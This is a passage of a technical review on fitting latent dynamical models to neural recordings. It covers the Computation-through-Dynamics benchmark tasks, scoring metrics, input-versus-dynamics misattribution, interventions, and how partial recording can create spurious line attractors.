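In the RandomTarget task, the network controls a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. It must move the hand to random targets after a go signal and correct for occasional pushes. Its inputs include muscle lengths and velocities and the positions of the hand and target, and its outputs are commands to the muscles.

The arm and the network form a loop. If s is the state of the arm, then

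sₜ₊₁ = arm(sₜ, h(zₜ))

and the sensory part of uₜ depends on sₜ. A command changes the position of the arm, which changes the next input to the network. In the other four tasks, the network's output has no effect on its inputs.

Versteeg and colleagues pushed the hand to the left or right during a reach and plotted the network's activity in a plane. One axis was the direction in latent space most closely related to the hand's sideways position, and the other was the direction that drives a chest muscle. The activity rotated in this plane, and the amount of rotation varied smoothly with the strength and direction of the push. They compare this to a feedback controller, which measures an error and corrects it. However, the rotation depends on the hand's movement as well as the network, because the hand's position is one of the network's inputs.

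The PhaseCodedMemory task imitates one way the hippocampus may store information. The network receives a steady reference oscillation and a stimulus on channel A or channel B. It must then produce its own oscillation, shifted relative to the reference by 0.2π after stimulus A and by 1.2π, half a cycle more, after stimulus B.

A neuron in such a network might fire at 2 + cos(ωt + 0.2π) spikes per second after stimulus A and at 2 + cos(ωt + 1.2π) after stimulus B. Its average rate is 2 in both cases, so the stimulus can be identified only from the timing of the peaks, which makes this a phase code. In a rate code, the averages would differ, for example 1.5 after A and 2.5 after B. In latent space, the trained network's activity follows a ring after either stimulus. The two rings overlap, and the activity on one is mainly a rotated version of the activity on the other.

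This dataset also imitates the sparse firing of the hippocampus. Its 600 neurons, 100 of them held out, each fire about 2 spikes per second. The other datasets have fewer than 100 neurons with higher rates, like recordings from electrode arrays in the cortex. The network has fewer than 600 units, so some units supply several neurons, each with its own random spikes.

In ChaoticDelayedMatching, the network receives two cues, each A or B, with a delay after each, and must report whether they match. Before training, Versteeg and colleagues scaled the network's random connections so that its dynamics were close to chaos. After training, a small disturbance to the starting state still grew in the latent space but shrank in the output. This is possible because the output depends on only some directions of the latent state, and the disturbance can grow in the others.

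This combination makes State R² harder to interpret. A model might learn the mechanism that compares the cues but start from a slightly wrong state. The error would then grow in directions that have no effect on the response, but State R² would still count it in full. A poor score on this task therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to learn the computation.

### Thirty-five models of the three-bit memory

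For their main experiment, Versteeg and colleagues fitted neural ODEs to the simulated spikes of the three-bit memory. They used 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 and 64 latent dimensions and trained five models from different random initializations at each size. All 35 models received the true inputs, which rules out dynamical misattribution, so the errors left to look for were underfitting and invented features.

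The smallest models underfitted. A two-dimensional model followed some of the changes in a held-out neuron's firing rate, but much less accurately than an eight-dimensional model. This is partly because two dimensions are too few. If three independent bits contribute equally to the log-rates, a linear readout of two latent variables can capture at most two thirds of the variance in the log-rates, however good the dynamics are.

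In the 2025 version, which had 30 models, none of them two-dimensional, Versteeg and colleagues found that a three-dimensional model also reconstructed the activity much less accurately than an eight-dimensional one. The cube would fit in three dimensions, but if the true network's activity leaves that space, for example while the network responds to a pulse, a model with a linear readout needs more variables to follow it. Limited training could also explain the poor reconstruction.

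The largest models produced features that the true network lacked. Versteeg and colleagues illustrate this with the eighth principal component of the models' latent activity, the direction with the eighth-largest variance. A linear map from the true latent state predicted this component fairly well in a model with eight dimensions but poorly in one with 32, so much of the larger model's activity in this direction had no linear counterpart in the true network. Across all the models, State R² and cycle-consistency both fell steadily as the number of dimensions rose.

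Between 8 and 16 dimensions, reconstruction had leveled off and the two measures of surplus activity were beginning to worsen. A separate comparison of how quickly nearby states diverge also favored these sizes. There is good reason to choose a model in this range, though the scores don't determine exactly how much surplus activity to accept for better reconstruction.

In the same experiment, co-smoothing had a strong linear relationship with Rate R², as did cycle-consistency with State R². This is encouraging for work on real recordings, since neither score requires the true rates or latent states. Versteeg and colleagues report a similar pattern of underfitting and invented features on the other datasets.

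However, the 35 models include some that are far too small and some that are far too large, and a score can separate those without helping much with finer choices. A researcher choosing the best of five models of the same size needs the scores to agree within that size, which a strong relationship across all sizes does not establish. The test also favored cycle-consistency because the true readout was linear in the log-rates, as the standard version of that score assumes.

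Independent evidence is more mixed. *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), a Princeton University senior thesis, applied the scores to a task in which a network compares two streams of random clicks. Rate R² and co-smoothing were robust across models, but the thesis describes State R² and cycle-consistency as reliable for low-dimensional models. This limitation matters because surplus activity is mainly a problem in high-dimensional models.

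The thesis also found that fitted models could match the data without preserving the timescales of the true network. In this kind of task, the timescale determines how long a click influences the decision. An eigenvalue of 0.99 per 10-millisecond bin gives a time constant of about one second, while 0.95 gives about 0.2 seconds. A network with the shorter time constant would make the decision in a different way, relying mostly on the latest clicks.

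### A phase code that looks like a rate code

Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS models of increasing latent size on the phase-coded memory task. As the models grew, Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Choosing a model by reconstruction would therefore have favored the largest models, whose latent activity was the least accurate.

In the true network, the latent states and the firing rates both form overlapping rings for stimuli A and B. In the fitted models, the firing rates still overlap, but the latent states form a separate group for each stimulus. A neuroscientist looking at those latent states would conclude that the circuit stores the stimulus in its average activity, as in a rate code, when it actually uses phase.

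A State R² of 0.92 may sound too high for such a mistake, but a simple calculation shows that it isn't. Suppose the model reproduces the true ring with radius r and adds one invented variable, equal to d after stimulus A and −d after stimulus B. The ring has variance r², the invented variable has variance d², and over whole cycles no affine map of the true state can predict any of the invented variable. So

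State R² = r² / (r² + d²).

With a State R² of 0.92, d is about 0.29r, so the two rings are separated by about 29% of their diameter. Even at 0.97, the separation is about 18%, which would be easy to see in a plot.

This may be why choosing the model by State R² would not have solved the problem. According to Versteeg and colleagues, none of the LFADS models they show recovered the geometry of the phase code, including the small ones with higher State R². A few percent of surplus variance can be harmless when scattered over many directions, but here it lay along the one distinction the experiment was about.

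The calculation also suggests why LFADS might add such a variable. LFADS has to produce oscillations with different timing after A and B, and a constant signal marking the stimulus is a convenient way to keep them apart. If the readout ignores that signal, it does not worsen reconstruction. Versteeg and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the separation appeared in the latent states but not in the rates.

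A researcher can look for the same mismatch in a model of real neurons by plotting the inferred rates next to the inferred latent states. If two conditions separate only in the latent states, the separation may be an artifact of the model. It could also be real activity that doesn't show up in the recorded neurons, so the mismatch is a reason for caution but doesn't prove the model wrong.

### A linear model that looks right on arm reaching

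For the arm-reaching task, Versteeg and colleagues plotted the three largest principal components of the latent activity for reaches in different directions. All three fitted models (LFADS, the GRU-based model and the linear model) appeared to capture the main structure, even though the linear model had failed on the three-bit memory task and on MultiTask.

All the models had received the true inputs, including the position of the hand, the state of the muscles and the location of the target. A linear model that starts at zero has the latent state

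ẑₜ = Buₜ₋₁ + ABuₜ₋₂ + A²Buₜ₋₃ + …,

which is a weighted sum of past inputs. If A = 0, the model has no internal dynamics at all, and its latent state is just a linear picture of the latest input. Even that picture would show separate, smooth paths for different reach directions, because the hand and the target are in different places.

The loop between network and arm strengthens the effect. The true network's commands moved the arm, so a fitted model that receives the arm's position also receives some information about the network's earlier activity, which it is supposed to infer.

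Versteeg and colleagues conclude that a match with the true latent activity is little evidence about the dynamics in this task. The linear model is a useful control because if a model with such limited dynamics looks right, looking right is weak evidence for the other models too. But the linear model may also have been partly correct, since Versteeg and colleagues describe the network's own dynamics as relatively simple. The plots don't show how much of the linear model's success came from the inputs and how much from suitable dynamics.

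This matters in practice to anyone who records from motor cortex and gives a model measured arm movements as inputs. A good fit could come largely from those measurements. Withholding the inputs avoids this problem, but the model then has to infer them, which brings back the risk of dynamical misattribution.

### Why there is no single ranking

The Neural Latents Benchmark used co-smoothing as its main score, and Versteeg and colleagues credit the benchmark with considerable progress in modeling methods. They also think that a single main score can lead researchers to pursue small improvements in it instead of trying to understand what the brain computes. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it. The Toolkit therefore reports reconstruction, simplicity (the absence of invented features) and input accuracy separately, so that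 researchers can see when one improves at the expense of another.

Their experiments support this choice. On the phase-coded memory task, choosing models by Rate R² alone would select those with the least accurate latent states. On the three-bit memory task, choosing by State R² alone would favor very small models that reconstruct the activity badly. On the arm-reaching task, even good scores on both metrics would leave the source of the activity uncertain.

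Having several scores makes it harder to say which of two models is better, and a developer can still draw attention to whichever score looks best. Versteeg and colleagues accept that there is no clear winner. They want developers to use the scores to find out what is wrong with a model and to choose simulated data that resemble the recordings they plan to study.

Most users of the earlier benchmark concentrated on a few of its datasets, so the Toolkit offers a small, selected set in the hope that researchers will adopt common standards. Its five datasets cannot represent every brain area, but users can add tasks and networks, or change the number of neurons, the noise and the readout.

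### Simulated neurons without spiking dynamics

The Toolkit first runs the network using continuous activity, then draws spikes from the result, so one neuron's spikes don't influence other neurons as they do in a brain. The datasets therefore can't test whether a model based on firing rates would miss a computation that depends on the exact timing of spikes. Versteeg and colleagues propose training networks of spiking neurons next, which would add the dynamics of cell membranes and synapses to the known system. They also mention that future datasets could include neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of many neurons at once.

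The other main simplification is the linear readout to the log-rates, which most of the scores also assume. The neural ODEs in the 35-model experiment therefore did not have to handle S-shaped response curves, which caused difficulty for linear readouts in the ODIN experiments. This means their results may be too optimistic for real neurons with strongly curved responses. Users can simulate such neurons with the Toolkit, but the linear scores would then be harder to interpret.

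## Inferring unseen inputs along with the dynamics

In most of the tests on trained networks, the fitted models received the true inputs. Neuroscientists rarely have the true inputs for a real recording, because electrodes measure a circuit's activity without showing which part of it came from outside the circuit. A model of such a recording has to infer the inputs, and may attribute their effects to the internal dynamics, or the reverse. A system with one variable is enough to show how this error, called dynamical misattribution, arises.

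### One pulse and three explanations

Suppose the true system is

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + u(t),

where x starts at 0 and the only input is a single pulse of size 1 at the start. Then x runs 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The system keeps 90% of its state at each step, so it has a memory that fades over roughly ten steps. A model with any other coefficient a can produce exactly the same x if its inputs make up the difference:

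û(t) = x(t+1) − a·x(t) = u(t) + (0.9 − a)·x(t)

| Coefficient a | Inputs the model needs | Sum of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1, 0, 0, … | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.4, 0.36, … | 5 |
| 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 10 |

The model with a = 0 has no memory, so its input supplies the whole state at every step. All three models fit perfectly. More trials would not help distinguish them, because the formula gives suitable inputs for any series of pulses.

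Choosing between the models requires an assumption about the inputs. A researcher who assumes the inputs are sparse, meaning zero most of the time, would pick the model with the smallest sum and get the true coefficient of 0.9.

In the reverse case, the circuit has no memory, so its true coefficient is 0, and another brain area sends it the decaying signal 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The activity x is the same as before, so the table is the same too, and the researcher again picks 0.9, which is now wrong. No method that relies on x alone can be right in both cases.

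Sparsity can also fail to favor either explanation. Suppose the circuit has coefficient a and the incoming signal itself fades with coefficient b, so that u(t+1) = b·u(t) + p(t+1), where p is a series of sparse pulses that reach the other area. Substituting u(t) = x(t+1) − a·x(t) gives

x(t+2) = (a + b)·x(t+1) − ab·x(t) + p(t+1).

Swapping a and b leaves this equation unchanged, so a circuit with coefficient 0.9 that receives a signal with coefficient 0.5 has exactly the same activity as a circuit with coefficient 0.5 that receives a signal with coefficient 0.9. The pulses are equally sparse in both cases.

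This ambiguity affects questions that neuroscientists ask. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* examines how a circuit gives evidence more weight in one context than in another. In a linear approximation, the lasting effect of a piece of evidence on the decision is s·b, where b is the pattern of activity that the evidence adds and the selection vector s describes how the recurrent dynamics convert that pattern into a decision. If s = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), the effect is 1. Changing either b to (0.2, 1) or s to (0.6, −0.4) reduces the effect to 0.2. The paper acknowledges that its analyses of experimental data could not distinguish a change in the dynamics from a change in the input, and suggests that LFADS or a similar method might help.

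### Scoring the inferred inputs

The Toolkit's score for inferred inputs is Input R². An affine map predicts the true inputs from the inferred ones, and the score is the share of the true variance that the prediction explains:

Input R² = Σᵢ Var(uᵢ) · R²(uᵢ, (Cû + d)ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(uᵢ)

In the one-variable example, suppose that pulses of random size and sign arrive at independent random times. The inferred input is then the true pulse plus (0.9 − a)·x(t), where x(t) has no correlation with the current pulse and 1/0.19 times its variance. This gives

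Input R² = 1 / (1 + (0.9 − a)²/0.19),

which is 1 for a = 0.9, about 0.54 for a = 0.5 and 0.19 for a = 0. Rate R² and State R² would be 1 for all three models. However, Input R² is not very sensitive to moderate errors. A model with a = 0.8 scores 0.95, although its memory has a time constant of 4.5 steps instead of 9.5.

Input R² comes from a regression that predicts the true inputs from the inferred ones, the reverse of State R², so it does not penalize superfluous inferred inputs. For example, the model with a = 0 could have two input channels, one carrying u(t) and the other carrying 0.9·x(t). Together they reproduce x without any internal dynamics. The regression uses the first channel and gives the second a weight of zero, so Input R² is 1.

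Versteeg and colleagues assume throughout their tests that the number of external inputs is known. This removes most of the problem, because a model with exactly as many input channels as there are independent true inputs can score perfectly only if those channels contain nothing but the true inputs. In a real recording the number is unknown, and they leave estimating it to future work.

### LFADS without the true inputs

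To test Input R², Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS models to the three-bit memory and used them to infer its inputs. The models differed in the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty on the inferred inputs. The team used a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom as the prior. It has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it favors inputs that are usually small and occasionally large, which suits a task whose inputs are brief pulses.

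Some of the models inferred inputs that looked like the pulses, while others inferred inputs that looked like the network's state, much as the model with a = 0 needs an input that copies x.

Many models with high co-smoothing and cycle-consistency had extremely poor Input R². These two scores depend only on the predicted rates and the latent activity, which can both be right when the inputs are wrong. Models with high and low Input R² could both infer latent activity almost identical to that of the true network, but only models with high Input R² reproduced the true network's cube of stable and unstable fixed points. The example model with low Input R² had no fixed points at the cube's corners and no unstable ones anywhere.

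The latent activity forms a cube in both models, but in the model with the weak penalty, the controller keeps the state at its corner by supplying an input for as long as the bit lasts. Anyone who plotted only the latent activity would miss this input and might conclude that the circuit stores each bit in a stable state of its own.

It also matters which true inputs the inferred inputs are compared with. In the three-bit memory, a pulse with the same sign as the stored bit hardly changes the state, so it leaves little trace in the spikes. Versteeg and colleagues therefore compared the inferred inputs with the effective inputs, the pulses that would flip a bit, as well as with all the true inputs. Some models matched the effective inputs quite well.

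A model's score can differ greatly depending on whether its inferred inputs are compared with the true inputs or only the effective ones. If pulses are equally large and have random signs, about half of them are redundant. Suppose redundant pulses leave no trace, so no model can detect them, and a model infers every effective pulse perfectly and nothing else. It would score 1 against the effective inputs but only 0.5 against the true ones.

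As the penalty increased, Input R² rose until the models began to underfit. If the penalty is too weak, the model uses inputs to explain changes that the dynamics should produce, and if it is too strong, it suppresses inputs the model needs. In the one-variable example with the correct coefficient of 0.9, a pulse of size û leaves a total squared error of 5.26·(1 − û)². Adding a penalty of λû² makes the best pulse 5.26/(5.26 + λ), so λ = 5.26 halves the pulse and every later value of x. The effect can be worse in the three-bit memory, where a pulse that is too small doesn't flip the bit at all.

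These results suggest a rule of raising the penalty on real recordings until co-smoothing starts to fall. On this dataset the rule would probably lead to a good model, because the true inputs are brief and the network's own dynamics hold the memory. But for a circuit that merely relays a slow signal from elsewhere, the rule would favor the wrong model. Versteeg and colleagues caution that settings that give good Input R² on this dataset are unlikely to work well on data with different properties.

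Finding better settings by Input R² requires the true inputs. Co-smoothing and cycle-consistency can be computed without knowing the true system, but the Toolkit has no such score for input accuracy. Versteeg and colleagues call this a major unresolved challenge. The alternatives are to make better assumptions about the inputs or to collect data that separate the inputs from the dynamics.

### Solving for the inputs

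Schimel, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *iLQR-VAE*, changed how a model infers its inputs. LFADS trains separate networks to estimate the inputs from the data, and these networks may be inaccurate if training data are scarce. iLQR-VAE instead computes, for each trial, the inputs that maximize

Σₜ ln p(yₜ | zₜ) + Σₜ ln p(uₜ)

under the current dynamics. Engineers face the same problem when they steer a machine along a desired path with as little effort as possible. The algorithm, an iterative linear quadratic regulator, repeatedly replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and the objective with a quadratic one, solves this simpler problem, and updates the trajectory. Because the inferred inputs follow directly from the dynamics, they stay consistent with the dynamics throughout training.

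Schimel and colleagues also used a Student prior, but learned its scale and tail heaviness during training. Heavy tails favor sparse inputs. For example, with five degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.01, the prior's penalty relative to no input is 23 nats for one input of size 1 and 91 nats for ten inputs of size 0.1. A Gaussian prior with the same scale favors spreading the input out, because its penalty is 5,000 nats for the one large input and 500 nats for the ten small ones.

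The main test of iLQR-VAE's input inference used a linear system with three latent variables, three input channels and ten noisy output signals. On each of 1,000 time steps, an input arrived with a probability of 3%. iLQR-VAE explained 94% of the variance in the true inputs, compared with 5% for LFADS, and recovered the eigenvalues of the dynamics almost perfectly.

This gap partly reflects the priors. LFADS had a Gaussian autoregressive prior, which favors smooth inputs, and a single series of 1,000 steps was too little data to override it. With a sparse prior, some LFADS models did infer the pulses of the three-bit memory. But when Schimel and colleagues simulated 56 trials with inputs that suited LFADS's prior, iLQR-VAE still did better, with an R² of 0.81 against 0.29. They suspect that LFADS did not have enough data to train the networks that infer its inputs.

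iLQR-VAE's success with these smoother inputs is a little surprising, because its prior treats inputs at different times as independent. Such a prior encourages the model to explain anything that persists over time by the dynamics. The number of latent variables probably limited this effect. In the earlier example with coefficients a and b, a model needs two variables to absorb both the circuit's memory and the input's. The fitted models belonged to the same class as the true system, with no variables to spare. A researcher who doesn't know the right size and chooses a larger model may lose this protection.

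On data from a linear system that had no inputs after its random starting state, iLQR-VAE first fitted the observations with large inputs, then phased them out as it learned the dynamics. A version that allowed no inputs after the starting state learned much more slowly, even though the system had none. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath had suspected the same of LFADS. iLQR-VAE also phased out its inputs on the Lorenz system, where the trained model predicted the state 50 steps ahead with an R² of 0.996.

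Schimel and colleagues then applied the method to monkeys reaching for a series of targets. The inferred inputs to motor cortex rose at about the time a target appeared and began to fall about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved. This timing would fit a circuit that receives visual signals during preparation and then runs largely by itself. They advise caution because the method used data from the whole trial, including later activity, to infer each input. The prior is another reason for caution, because if another area sent motor cortex a smooth signal during the movement, the dynamics of a model with 50 latent variables could easily account for that signal without an input. Schimel and colleagues themselves describe the separation of inputs from dynamics as degenerate in general, especially with little data or a prior that doesn't match the true inputs.

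### Differences between repeated trials

Variation between trials can provide evidence that the average activity lacks. Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023) use it in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*. A residual is the difference between activity on one trial and the average over trials of the same kind. If every trial has the same input u(t) plus independent noise ε(t), subtracting the average from the one-variable system removes the input and leaves

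r(t+1) = a·r(t) + ε(t).

In the original case, where the circuit has a memory, a deviation from the average shrinks by only 10% per step, whereas in the reversed case it disappears after one step. The averages are the same in both cases, but we can infer the coefficient from the residuals.

Measurement noise biases the estimate toward zero. If the noise has the same variance as the true residual, regressing each measured residual on the previous one gives a slope of 0.45 instead of 0.9. A ratio of two covariances avoids this bias. With independent measurement noise, the covariance between measured residuals is aV one step apart and a²V two steps apart, where V is the variance of the true residual, so dividing the second by the first gives a.

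Residuals could help distinguish three theories of how a circuit makes a decision. In a point attractor, activity decays toward a single resting state, and the inputs have to sustain the decision. A line attractor keeps a running total of the evidence. A bistable system moves by itself toward one of two stable states, one for each choice. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* notes, crediting Galgali and colleagues, that all three can generate indistinguishable trajectories. Small deviations, however, shrink in the point attractor, persist along the line attractor, and grow near the unstable state that separates the two choices in the bistable system.

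The method assumes that inputs vary independently from one moment to the next. Suppose the circuit has no memory, but the input is slightly stronger on some trials and this excess fades with a coefficient of 0.9. The residuals will also have a coefficient of 0.9, so the original ambiguity returns.

### Supplying the inputs that can be measured

Experimenters can control or easily measure some inputs, such as an image on a screen. Supplying these inputs to the model narrows the choice of dynamics. For example, if a model of the one-variable system receives the true pulse and cannot add other inputs, a coefficient of 0 predicts no activity after the first step, which is clearly wrong.

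Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi's *BRAID* gives a recurrent network measured inputs and trains it to forecast future activity as well as fit present activity. Forecasting makes the dynamics matter more, because the model cannot use later observations to correct its state. In the one-variable system, a forecast k steps ahead depends on aᵏ. If a is really 0.9, a model that uses 0.8 is off by 11% after one step and by 69% after ten. *BRAID* reports that the method learns the intrinsic dynamics accurately in nonlinear simulations.

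A forecast can also mislead if the model lacks an important input. Suppose x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 0.1 and x starts at 1, so the constant input of 0.1 holds it there. A model with the correct coefficient but no input predicts that x will decay to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A model with a coefficient of 1 and no input predicts that x will stay at 1, which is correct. Choosing between the two models by prediction error would therefore select the wrong coefficient.

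*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a similar result in a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit is fully known. It evaluates a model that reflects the true circuit, both with the visual input and with that input set to zero. Without the input, the model's activity decays to rest. But a simple baseline that predicts no change in activity does well because the visual input keeps the simulated fish's activity steady, even though the baseline represents neither the input nor the circuit.

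Supplying measured inputs does not identify the unmeasured ones. If a visual area receives both an image and a signal about attention, a model given only the image must attribute the effects of attention to its dynamics, infer a second input, or leave them unexplained. The supplied inputs can also contain much of the structure found in the activity, as they did in the arm-reaching task.

### Disturbing the circuit

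A disturbance of known size gives more direct evidence. In the one-variable system, suppose an experimenter adds 1 to the state on half the trials. The difference between the two sets of trials decays as 1, 0.9, 0.81 if the circuit has a memory, and disappears after the first step if it doesn't. The unseen input cancels if it is the same on average in both sets. It won't be the same if the area that sends the input reacts to the disturbance, because the response then includes the loop between the two areas.

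*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* tests this approach on the three decision-making systems. The bistable one has

dx₁/dt = −0.6x₁³ + 2x₁ + 0.1,

with stable states near −1.80 and 1.85 and an unstable one near −0.05, while a second variable decays to a fixed value. Each dataset contained 40 trials of 20 seconds, with random pulses on two channels. All of these pulses were hard interventions, which set a latent variable to a chosen value regardless of its past. A model with nonlinear dynamics recovered the flow of all three systems. A linear model recovered the point and line attractors but merged the two stable states of the bistable system into one, so disturbances do not help a model that cannot represent the true dynamics.

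The nonlinear model's predictions of the latent trajectories on the bistable system were close to chance without disturbances and nearly perfect with about 600 across the dataset. Its reconstruction of the observations stayed near its maximum even when it failed to recover the latent trajectories. For a fixed number of pulses, varying their strength helped more than varying their timing. Varied pulses push the state into more regions, so the data determine more of the dynamics.

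Real stimulation may add to a neuron's activity without overriding its past. The model recovered the latent states poorly when the simulated pulses were purely additive, and its accuracy improved gradually as the pulses overrode more of the past. When they overrode it completely, the model's correlation with the true latent trajectories reached 0.98. Two comparison models never did as well, although one of them could represent every kind of pulse in the test. An additive push is sufficient in the one-variable example, but a model with several variables must also infer which of them each pulse affects. Overriding a variable provides better evidence of which one was affected because it removes the past's influence on that variable.

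These simulations leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is recovering the right dynamics while also inferring a structured, unseen input. The models received every pulse as a known input, and the only other influence on the latent state was random noise. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that simulated disturbances could help to assess inferred inputs. A version of the three-bit memory with both known disturbances and hidden pulses would directly test whether a model can infer the input and recover the dynamics together.

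### Recording the areas that send the inputs

Versteeg and colleagues also expect simultaneous recordings from several areas to be essential. If electrodes record the area that sends an input, a model can use that area's activity in place of some of what it would otherwise have to infer. The model still has to estimate how much of the receiving area's activity comes from this connection.

*Identifying interactions across brain areas while accounting for individual-neuron dynamics* (2025) shows that a model can confuse inputs with a neuron's own dynamics even when both areas are recorded. Its model explains each neuron's log firing rate as the sum of that neuron's own dynamics and a coupling term from other neurons. One simulation removed the smoothness penalty on the neurons' own dynamics, increased the number of curves available to describe them from 10 to 50, and increased the number of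 latent variables describing each trial from 4 to 64. The estimated total log firing rate still matched the truth closely, but the estimate of the neurons' own dynamics had absorbed activity that belonged to the coupling. The paper avoids this by requiring those dynamics to be smooth, so the separation again depends on an assumption.

An unrecorded third area can make two areas look connected when they are not. Suppose it sends the same signal to area A at one step and to area B at the next. Activity in A then predicts activity in B, and a model of the two areas may infer that A drives B. Kong and colleagues list this confusion between causal influence and common drive among the field's open problems. Recording the third area would expose the mistake. Disturbing A could also expose it, even without that recording, because B would not respond.

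## Recording only some of the neurons

Unrecorded neurons within the area under study can make a fitted model inaccurate, just as an unrecorded brain area can. Neuroscientists can now record up to tens of thousands of neurons at once, but this is still a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested how the missing neurons affect a fitted model in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*. They simulated a "teacher" network and fitted a "student" model to the activity of some of the teacher's neurons.

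The test was easy in other respects. The student received the teacher's firing rates instead of spikes, and the only outside influences were a known input or random noise. In most experiments, the student's neurons followed the same equation as the teacher's. Some students still reproduced the activity almost perfectly with a mechanism that the teacher lacked.

### Two ways to keep a running total

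The first experiment used two teachers that integrate their input, meaning that they keep a running total of it. The brain needs such a circuit to hold the eyes still after a movement, for example. Both teachers follow

τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu,

where z is the activity of all D neurons, J contains the connection weights, and b distributes the input u. Without connections, a neuron's activity fades with time constant τ. A pattern of activity that is an eigenvector of J with a real eigenvalue λ below 1 fades with time constant τ/(1 − λ).

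In a line attractor, the stable fixed points form a line. The network has one when a single pattern of activity has an eigenvalue of 1, so that any amount of activity in that pattern persists. Input moves the state along the line, and activity in other patterns dies out. The weights must be precise, because lowering the eigenvalue from 0.999 to 0.99 shortens the time constant from 1,000τ to 100τ.

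The other teacher is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity excites the next but not itself. All the eigenvalues of J are zero, so every time constant is τ. The network can still retain an input for roughly Dτ, because a signal takes that long to travel down the chain.

The chain is a non-normal network, meaning its weight matrix J does not satisfy JJᵀ = JᵀJ. Activity patterns in a normal network do not interact, and each fades at its own rate, but in a non-normal network one pattern can drive another. This effect, called feedforward amplification, can make activity grow or last much longer than the eigenvalues suggest. The links may connect patterns spread across the whole population, so the chain may not be visible in the activity of individual neurons.

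### A false line attractor from 25 neurons

Each teacher had 500 neurons. The line attractor had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and 499 of 0.2. In the chain, every pattern was also connected directly to the last pattern, which kept most of the activity within a few dimensions. Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons, or 25, and fitted a linear dynamical system with five latent variables as the student, giving it the true input.

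To identify the student's mechanism, they converted the eigenvalues of its dynamics into time constants and plotted the flow of its latent state. They also used a line attractor score from *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023). The score is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. A score above 1 counts as evidence of an approximate line attractor. This threshold is lenient, since τ₁ only has to be more than twice τ₂.

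Both students fitted the activity very well, and both scored above 6, so each one's slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. This was qualitatively correct for the line attractor, although the student underestimated the longest time constant. It was wrong for the chain, which has a true score of 0 because all its time constants are equal.

The recording was probably too short to distinguish the two teachers well. It lasted 50τ, a tenth of the time a chain of 500 patterns can hold a memory. A longer recording might have shown the chain losing its memory.

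### How a missing neuron becomes a slow mode

To explain the error, Qian and colleagues studied linear networks that receive only random noise. The teacher has weights B, and the student has weights A and one neuron for each of the d recorded ones:

τ dz/dt = −z + Bz + noise

τ dx/dt = −x + Ax + noise

The fit is a regression. Moving −z to the left side of the teacher's equation shows that τ dz/dt + z equals each neuron's input from the network plus noise. The student has to predict this quantity from the recorded neurons alone. With unlimited data, the estimate is

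Â = PBSPᵀ(PSPᵀ + ρI)⁻¹,

where P selects the recorded neurons, S is the covariance of the teacher's activity, and ρ is a small penalty on large weights. The first part, PBSPᵀ, is the covariance between the recorded neurons' inputs and their activity. If the recording includes every neuron and ρ approaches zero, Â equals B.

Now suppose the recording contains only one neuron, z₁, and ρ is negligible. Let v be the variance that z₁ would have with its own noise and no connections. In the steady state, the variance of z₁ doesn't change, which requires

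Cov(input, z₁) = Var(z₁) − v.

Dividing by Var(z₁) gives the student's only weight:

Â = 1 − v/Var(z₁).

The student's time constant is therefore τ · Var(z₁)/v. The more the rest of the network adds to the neuron's fluctuations, the slower the student becomes, even if the teacher has no slow pattern.

Suppose neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with a weight of 1, and only neuron 1 is recorded. The variance of neuron 1 is 1.5v, so Â is 1/3 and the student's time constant is 1.5τ. The student therefore gives neuron 1 a connection to itself, which Qian and colleagues call a spurious autapse. Neuron 1's activity carries information about neuron 2, which drives it, and the student uses that information in place of neuron 2's unrecorded activity.

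The fit gives little warning. The correlation between the neuron's activity at one moment and its activity τ later is 0.49 in the teacher and 0.51 in the student. Longer chains make the false time constant longer:

| Neurons in the chain | Every time constant of the teacher | Time constant of a student that sees only the last neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | τ | 1.5τ |
| 10 | τ | 3.5τ |
| 100 | τ | 11.3τ |
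| 500 | τ | 25.2τ |

If the recording includes the last d neurons of the chain, all but one of them get their input from another recorded neuron, and the student learns those connections correctly. The exception is the first recorded neuron, whose input comes from an unrecorded one. For a very long chain, the covariance between neurons i and j near its end is proportional to

√(D/π) − |i − j|/2.

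The first term is the same for every pair, so as D grows, neighboring neurons become almost perfectly correlated. The best substitute for the missing neuron is then the first recorded neuron. In the limit, the student is a chain of d neurons whose first neuron excites itself with a weight of 1. It has one eigenvalue of 1 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 0, so it is a line attractor.

The networks in the first experiment are far from the limit in size. In a chain of 500 neurons with 25 recorded, the correlation between the neurons at the two ends of the recorded stretch is only about 0.3, compared with 1 in the limit. The evidence at realistic sizes therefore comes from simulations. Qian and colleagues kept the student at 25 neurons and enlarged the teacher up to 1,000. Beyond a certain teacher size, the gap between the student's two longest time constants grew rapidly.

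A chain's eigenvalues are also very sensitive to small errors in its weights. If a chain of 25 neurons has a stray connection with weight one millionth from its end back to its start, all its eigenvalues move from 0 to a magnitude of 10^(−6/25), or about 0.58. A student that gets nearly every weight right can therefore have eigenvalues with magnitudes well above zero.

### Networks that partial recording does not slow down

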